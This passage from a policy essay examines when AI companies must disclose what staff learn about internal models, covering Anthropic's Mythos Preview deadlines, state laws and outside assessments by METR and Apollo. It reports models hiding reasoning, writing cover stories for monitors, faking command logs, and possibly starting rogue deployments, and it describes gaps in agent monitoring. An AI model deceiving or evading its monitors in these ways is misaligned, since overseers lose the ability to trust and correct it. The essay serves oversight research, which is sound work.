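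The rule can also be read so that Anthropic missed no deadline. An increase in risk need not be significant, especially if the risk is still very low. Using the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research would have brought it under the rule automatically, but Anthropic may not have considered its use to be of that kind. A footnote also limits the rule to risks "arising from the capability thresholds", which might mean only risks from models near or above a threshold. Finally, the 30 days run from a determination, not from staff access, and Anthropic might have made that determination in late March, or never.

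The critic who wrote the post asked Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own model, whether the rule applied. It answered that there was a strong case that it did, because Anthropic would hardly have written such a detailed risk analysis if the added risk were insignificant. The critic disagreed, because the analysis was meant to find out whether the risk was significant. That seems right, and the critic reasonably concluded that it was unclear whether Anthropic had broken this rule.

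Anthropic's system card cites the rule on releasing a significantly more capable model as the reason for the publication. According to the post, Anthropic did not state plainly whether Mythos Preview had also met the conditions of the 30-day rule. One sentence giving the answer and the date Anthropic reached it would have settled much of the dispute.

#### Whether early access was a public deployment

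The critic thought it more likely that Anthropic had broken the other rule. By 7 April, many of its launch partners, including some of the world's largest technology companies, had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The system card's explanation suggests that giving the model to selected organisations was a public deployment. If so, the early access should arguably have counted too, and the discussion was weeks late.

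One commenter replied that "public deployment" more naturally means that an ordinary member of the public can use the model, which was never true of Mythos Preview. On this view, Anthropic may have copied the explanation from an earlier system card, or written it while still planning a general release. Another commenter objected that Anthropic repeatedly implies a commitment, then adopts a narrower reading when people accuse it of breaking its word.

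The policy didn't define public deployment, so neither side can prove its case from the text. California's definition is more precise because it depends on why a third party has the model. Access for the partners' own security work would count as deployment, while access mainly to help Anthropic evaluate the model would not. Anthropic described the early access as a "limited research access program", which could describe either kind of access.

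### Deadlines that start with a determination

The 30-day rule has a weakness, whatever Anthropic intended. The verdict on the same publication would change with the date of a determination, as the table shows.

| Date of determination | Deadline | Publication on 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 26 March | 12 days late |
| 8 March | 7 April | On the last day |
| 1 April | 1 May | 24 days early |
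| Never | None | Not required by this rule |

The critic also counts the first day, which moves those deadlines a day earlier but makes little difference. The policy did not say when Anthropic had to decide whether an internal model was covered. Outsiders therefore could not tell which row applied, and a company with such a policy can delay its deadline by not deciding.

The delay need not be deliberate. Anthropic knew too little about the early versions to make a well-founded determination on 24 February, which supports the view that it kept to the letter of the policy. But because the 30 days start only when a company makes a determination, a company that investigates slowly gets more time than one that investigates quickly. Staff who suspect a problem may even have a small incentive not to ask for an official determination.

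In the invented training run, the determination comes in week 21 and the release in week 24. A 30-day deadline counted from the determination would fall in week 25, a week after customers received the model. If the 30 days started with internal deployment in week 18, the company would have to publish by week 22.

The critic proposes requiring companies to decide whether a model is covered before deploying it internally. If the company had decided that Mythos Preview was covered, the deadline would have been 26 March at the latest. But a company would be making this decision when it knows least about the model, and might rule out a risk that later use would reveal. To address this, it could publish a short preliminary statement and correct it later, much as California lets developers amend an incident report.

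New York's reasonable-belief test is another solution. Under that test, the 30-day rule would depend on when Anthropic had enough evidence to believe that the model posed significant added risk, rather than when it officially reached that conclusion. Investigators would need dated records to establish this, but they could use staff messages and monitoring logs.

Anthropic revised the rule on 2 April, five days before it published the system card. Under version 3.1, it compared an internal model with the models in an earlier Risk Report instead of with public models. By then, any deadline counted from 24 February had passed, so the revision could not affect that part of the dispute. Version 3.4 has the same weakness.

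### Proposals for reporting on internal use

Delaney and colleagues published their guide on 27 April 2026, less than three weeks after the Mythos system card. They designed a single type of report to satisfy the California, New York and EU rules, which all leave companies a lot of freedom over what to include. Much of the guide goes beyond what the laws require.

They mainly propose that a company write a risk report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. A model is covered if it poses a higher risk than any the company has released. It may do so because it is more capable, because it lacks safeguards, as a helpful-only version does, or because a new training method makes misalignment harder to rule out. This criterion depends on relative risk, so it could cover a powerful model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

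The company would then check whether its existing argument for safety still held. That argument covers whether a model or a malicious employee has the means and motive to cause serious harm, and the opportunity to do it undetected. If any of the three had increased, the company would send regulators an update within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months, because many small changes can add up to a much riskier system.

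Under this procedure, an informal finding can affect what a company must tell regulators. If the company's argument assumes that its model can't attack real software, the engineer's attack in week 14 undermines the part about means. The company would owe regulators an update if it had already deployed the model internally. In the invented example, deployment doesn't begin until week 18, so the finding would belong in the first report. Arguments based on means are the most likely to fail as models become more capable.

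Under the guide, companies should also report any worrying autonomous behaviour that staff observe during internal use, with a deliberately low threshold for including it. Reports should present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. This would make it harder for companies to leave out an awkward discovery just because nobody had formally tested for it.

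For Mythos Preview, a 14-day deadline starting on 24 February would have fallen on 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic published. The report would have gone to regulators, with a public summary that could leave out sensitive details. But Anthropic did not yet know about many of the most concerning behaviours in February, so an early report might have been falsely reassuring. The guide partly addresses this by calling for a new report after a significant, unforeseen incident.

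The proposal only partly solves the problem of delayed determinations, because someone at the company must still decide that its safety argument has failed. The three-month report limits the delay, and would be more effective if the company also had to list significant staff findings it had not yet assessed, so that regulators could ask about them.

### What staff can disclose

If a company doesn't report what its staff have seen, the staff may try to report it themselves. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting something they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to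 investigate.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee proves in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Unlike the rest of the law, these protections cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, not just those above 10²⁶ operations. But they may not cover the engineer in week 14, who works on training rather than safety. One attack on old software might also not be enough to show a specific and substantial danger. Employees who aren't covered can still use California's general protections for reporting violations of the law, but a model doesn't break the law by gaining a new ability.

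Before passing SB 53, legislators removed its whistleblower protections for contractors, who may do much of a company's outside testing. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

In November 2026, staff concerns became public through unnamed sources. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, including some that hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

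The account has so many sources that it is good evidence these worries were common among people close to the work. It is much weaker evidence about any particular model, because readers don't learn which checkpoint misbehaved, what it was doing or how often it happened. The sources' anonymity is understandable, since SB 53 doesn't include journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures, but it makes claims harder for outsiders to follow up.

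If a model writes a false account of its reasoning to mislead its monitors, that could fall into California's fourth category of incident. The companies had to report it only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke deception and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Any report would be confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a combined, anonymised summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed, so readers may be unable to tell whether it includes the behaviour these sources described.

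## Checking from outside what a company knew and when

An outside evaluator could test a finished model, find the kind of behaviour Mills's sources described, and still be unable to tell which checkpoint first showed it or when staff first noticed it.

### What the final model leaves out

A model's weights don't record who prompted it or what they saw. Suppose an evaluator receives the release candidate in week 20 of the invented training run and gets it to write a working attack. That shows what the model can do in week 20, but the result would be the same whether an engineer had seen it do this in week 14 or nobody had tried until week 19.

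With the earlier checkpoints, the evaluator could estimate when the model gained the ability. To learn when somebody at the company found out, the evaluator would need company records or information from staff.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that signs of scheming might also appear during post-training and then fade before training ends. A scheming model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A test of the final checkpoint would miss such a model only if the model chose well when to scheme and testers also couldn't understand its reasoning. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, and that nobody has yet seen it emerge outside experiments.

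Firmer evidence shows that a related trait can change a great deal within one training run. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3, whose rate of mentioning that it might be in a test rose from 2% early in one stage of reinforcement learning to over 20% later. Someone with only the final version would see the higher rate and have no way of knowing that it had risen.

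### How long evaluators have had

Outside evaluators have usually had a few days to a few weeks with a model, shortly before its release. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, researching them with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checking the results. The table gives a selection, with a more recent figure for Astra from Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*.

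| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
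| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days, with a near-final version |

These are only the cases with a published duration, so they may not be typical. The EU Code of Practice describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR came closest to that with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before release. METR also had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week, which let it examine the model before training had finished, but examining a single checkpoint can't show when an ability appeared.

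In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days to test a model where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers often share one online connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Companies grant this time and access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that as a result "you have to stay on their good side".

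Apollo Research's three days with Astra show how little a short test can establish. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo could read its reasoning on only two of the three days. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. It gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

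More time would improve these tests, but even an evaluator who had six months with the release candidate could not learn about week 14 from them.

### Training-run assessments

Apollo proposes that outsiders examine all of post-training, in what it calls a training-run assessment. The assessor might look at intermediate checkpoints, training data and the company's response to warning signs. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, thinks, as METR does, that inspecting a model at release is too late because it can do harm well before then.

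Testing intermediate checkpoints is the easiest part to arrange. The assessor can send the company a fixed set of tests to run, or the company can let the assessor connect to the checkpoints. Apollo prefers the second option because the assessor can then follow up on odd results. Such tests could show that the week 13 checkpoint was already able to write an attack, but not whether anyone had asked it to.

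Inspecting the training data is a more thorough check. It can cover the example answers the model learned from, the tasks it practised on and transcripts of its attempts. The transcripts could reveal a lot about hacking. For example, a model might have broken into a practice system during reinforcement learning in week 12, two weeks before the engineer tried anything, and a program might have scored the attempt without anyone reading it. The company would then have had the evidence, but probably nobody there would have known about it.

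A process review comes closest to showing what staff noticed. The company keeps a log of the observations that led it to change the training, along with each change. For example, if a model starts cheating on a task, engineers may fix the task and return to an earlier checkpoint, or they may add training data meant to suppress the cheating. Apollo worries that many such fixes, each sensible on its own, could together teach a model to look well behaved. The log would be valuable for dating a discovery because it ties an observation to a day and a decision.

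However, the log would probably omit the engineer's attack, because nobody changed the training in response and so there was no decision to record. Apollo designed the review to find scheming. A reviewer interested in dangerous capabilities would have to ask for a broader log that also covers surprising observations nobody acted on.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, list the company's systems, staff and documents as sources of information. An evaluator could test internal models, interview engineers, attend meetings, read internal messaging channels and ask for records of past decisions. Of all the outside arrangements, this one gives the best chance of learning about an engineer's surprising chat with a model, because the evaluator might read a message about it or hear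 about it in conversation.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks testing the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The researcher found that it ignored activity outside Claude Code and missed calls to subagents, the helpers a main agent delegates work to. Changing one setting could also make an agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere else. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to find without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed the subagent problem in less than a day.

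In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. The work took six days on site instead of the planned two. There were roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far more than the investigators could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators could not question the model involved.

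That investigation also found that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because systems had reset or sessions had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands. Anyone dating a discovery from logs should expect similar gaps and check important entries against another source.

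By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Amodei promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of ongoing access, with a detailed public report at least every three months.

An embedded evaluator might still have no mandate to look for informal findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend a minimum scope that covers monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents and the alignment of models. They list dangerous capabilities and the company's decision-making as possible additions. An evaluator who keeps to the minimum could read the engineer's message and reasonably decide that it was outside their scope. The agreement with the company would have to state that the evaluator may investigate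 when staff first saw a capability and what happened next.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a broader approach in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, and answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their own use of AI and their monitoring.

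METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it divided the problem into three parts:

- **Ability.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also asked how the companies used agents for real work.
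- **Willingness.** METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports from the companies and cases of cheating in its own tests.
- **Safeguards.** METR combined information from the companies with experiments on models' reasoning and the results of the three weeks at Anthropic.

It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

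The companies let METR publish without their approval, which makes the conclusions more credible. But the published report omits some supporting context, and readers can't see where each omission is. METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of such risks so far, which may be true, but METR is judging its own work.

The assessment's most useful feature for dating informal findings is that it covered a period of time at each company instead of one model at its release, so it could include a model that a company never planned to sell. METR did not set out to establish when staff first noticed each ability, but in its next questionnaire it could ask for the five most surprising abilities that staff had seen in any checkpoint since the last report, with the date of each observation and of any formal test that followed. Because the companies would be reporting on themselves,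 METR would need to check a few of the answers against the original messages and logs.

### Internal audit

Internal audit is the in-house alternative. Many large companies have a department that checks whether other departments follow the rules and reports to the board. At an AI company, its staff could pick 50 probing sessions at random each month, check that the logs were complete and find out whether any surprising results had reached the right person. The company would not have to reveal trade secrets to outsiders.

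*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, acknowledges that a company's own testing teams have deep access and a lot of expertise, but argues that outsiders bring a wider range of skills. Internal auditors also have a conflict of interest, because a damaging finding could hurt their employer, and the public would normally never see that finding. An outside assessor can reduce this problem by repeating a sample of their checks and publishing how often the results agreed.

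The White House Accord commits its signatories to having both an internal team and an outside auditor. Charnock and colleagues also cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow its rules on safety frameworks. But these auditors can only check a company against existing rules. If no rule requires a company to act on an informal finding, the company could ignore the week 14 attack and still pass the audit.

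### Dating the first sign of a capability

To see how an assessor might work out what a company knew, take the version of the invented case in which the engineer told two colleagues and filed no report. The company has since released the model, and an assessor wants to know when staff first learned that it could attack real software. The assessor would ask for these records:

| Record | What to look for |
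|---|---|
| Access logs | Who loaded each checkpoint, when, and with which tools |
| Saved prompts and outputs | The first request for an attack and the first success |
| Staff messages | The first mention to another person, and any reply |
| Meeting notes | Whether a manager heard about it, and what they decided |
| Evaluation requests | Who asked for a formal test, when, and for what reason |
| Decision records | The date of the determination and the evidence for it |
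| Saved checkpoints | The earliest version on which the attack works |

The assessor could start from the determination and work backwards, searching for the name of the software under attack and for words such as "exploit". Put in order, the results might look like this:

| Date | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Week 14, Wednesday | Access log and saved outputs | The engineer loads a new checkpoint and gets a working attack |
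| Week 14, Thursday | Staff messages | The engineer tells two colleagues |
| Week 15, Monday | Meeting notes | Somebody mentions that the model is "good at security", and the meeting moves on |
| Week 16, Tuesday | Evaluation request | The training team asks for formal tests because effective compute has reached the trigger |
| Week 16, Thursday | Evaluation log | The first formal hacking test begins |
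| Week 21, Friday | Decision record | The company determines that the model has crossed the threshold |

The first formal test came 15 days after the first recorded sign, and the determination came 51 days after that sign. The reason given in the evaluation request is as important as its date. The training team mentioned only effective compute, so the engineer's result had probably not reached the people who ordered the tests. If the team had cited the attack, the 15 days would be the time the company took to respond to it.

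#### How precise the date is

Somebody knew by the Wednesday of week 14 at the latest, but another employee may have seen an attack earlier, in a session that left no record. If a tenth of sessions are missing at random, the chance that five separate sessions are all missing is only one in 100,000. An ability that several people noticed is therefore much easier to date than one that a single person saw once.

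The assessor can use saved checkpoints to estimate the earliest date staff could have learned of the ability. The assessor runs the engineer's prompt on each checkpoint and finds the earliest one that succeeds. If the prompt works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts will all fail, and about a 5% chance that 60 will. Suppose 60 attempts produce no successes on the week 12 checkpoint and four on the week 13 checkpoint. Staff then probably first learned of the ability between week 13 and the Wednesday of week 14. This method fails if the company has deleted its old checkpoints, or if a different prompt would have worked on an earlier one.

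#### Judging the gap fairly

An assessor who knows what happened later will find the early message more striking than it seemed at the time. To correct for this, the assessor can collect every message from the same month in which somebody called a checkpoint surprisingly good at something. It is easier to understand why nobody acted on the engineer's message if there were 60 like it and only one proved important than if there were three, all about hacking.

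A gap alone doesn't prove that the company broke a rule, but it could matter legally, for instance in determining when New York's 72-hour period for reporting an incident began.

### Objections from companies and staff

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as a new training method. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. To protect ideas, it has to rely on confidentiality agreements and on waiting periods before assessors may join a competitor, because assessors will remember what they learn. Certain senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for banks they have supervised. An assessor needs relatively few technical secrets to work out when a company discovered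 something, although a search of staff messages will turn up unrelated plans and personal matters. The company's lawyers could remove these before the assessor sees the messages, provided the assessor can challenge what they remove.

Lawyers may have a stronger objection, which is that once a company has given a document to an assessor, a court may order the company to disclose it, as happened to Capital One with a consultant's report on a data breach. A dated timeline of what staff knew would be very useful to anyone suing the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle such orders, but accept that companies must bear much of this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would provide little assurance.

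The work can also be expensive. The AI analysis for the OpenAI investigation alone cost about $400,000, and few organisations have the skills to do it. Apollo replies that training-run assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. It also concedes that they may not save developers much money, because companies already look hard for faults that hurt their products. Reconstructing one capability should cost far less than the OpenAI investigation if the company's logs are searchable.

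Charnock and colleagues recognise that staff may respond by censoring themselves or switching to channels the evaluator can't see, and recommend comparing several sources. Access logs are useful here because engineers can discuss an attack in person but have to load the checkpoint on the company's computers. If the logs contain 30 hacking sessions and the message archive contains no mention of them, the assessor knows whom to interview. Interviews depend on people's memories and their willingness to talk, though, so the assessor might learn that a conversation took place without establishing who understood its importance.

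An evaluator's independence is harder to protect. An evaluator who spends a year at a company will make friends there, and one whose access depends on the company's consent has a reason to be tactful. Charnock et al. recommend rotating staff, having colleagues outside the company review the findings, and letting evaluators control what they publish. Even with these measures, a company can decline to invite a critical evaluator back.

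The organisations proposing these checks would gain influence, and possibly income, if such assessments became standard. Apollo Research says it intends to carry out training-run assessments itself, and it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose. METR already does embedded work. Their experience is a good reason to take their proposals seriously despite this interest. Companies could bring in several organisations so that none becomes the sole judge, but few are currently qualified.
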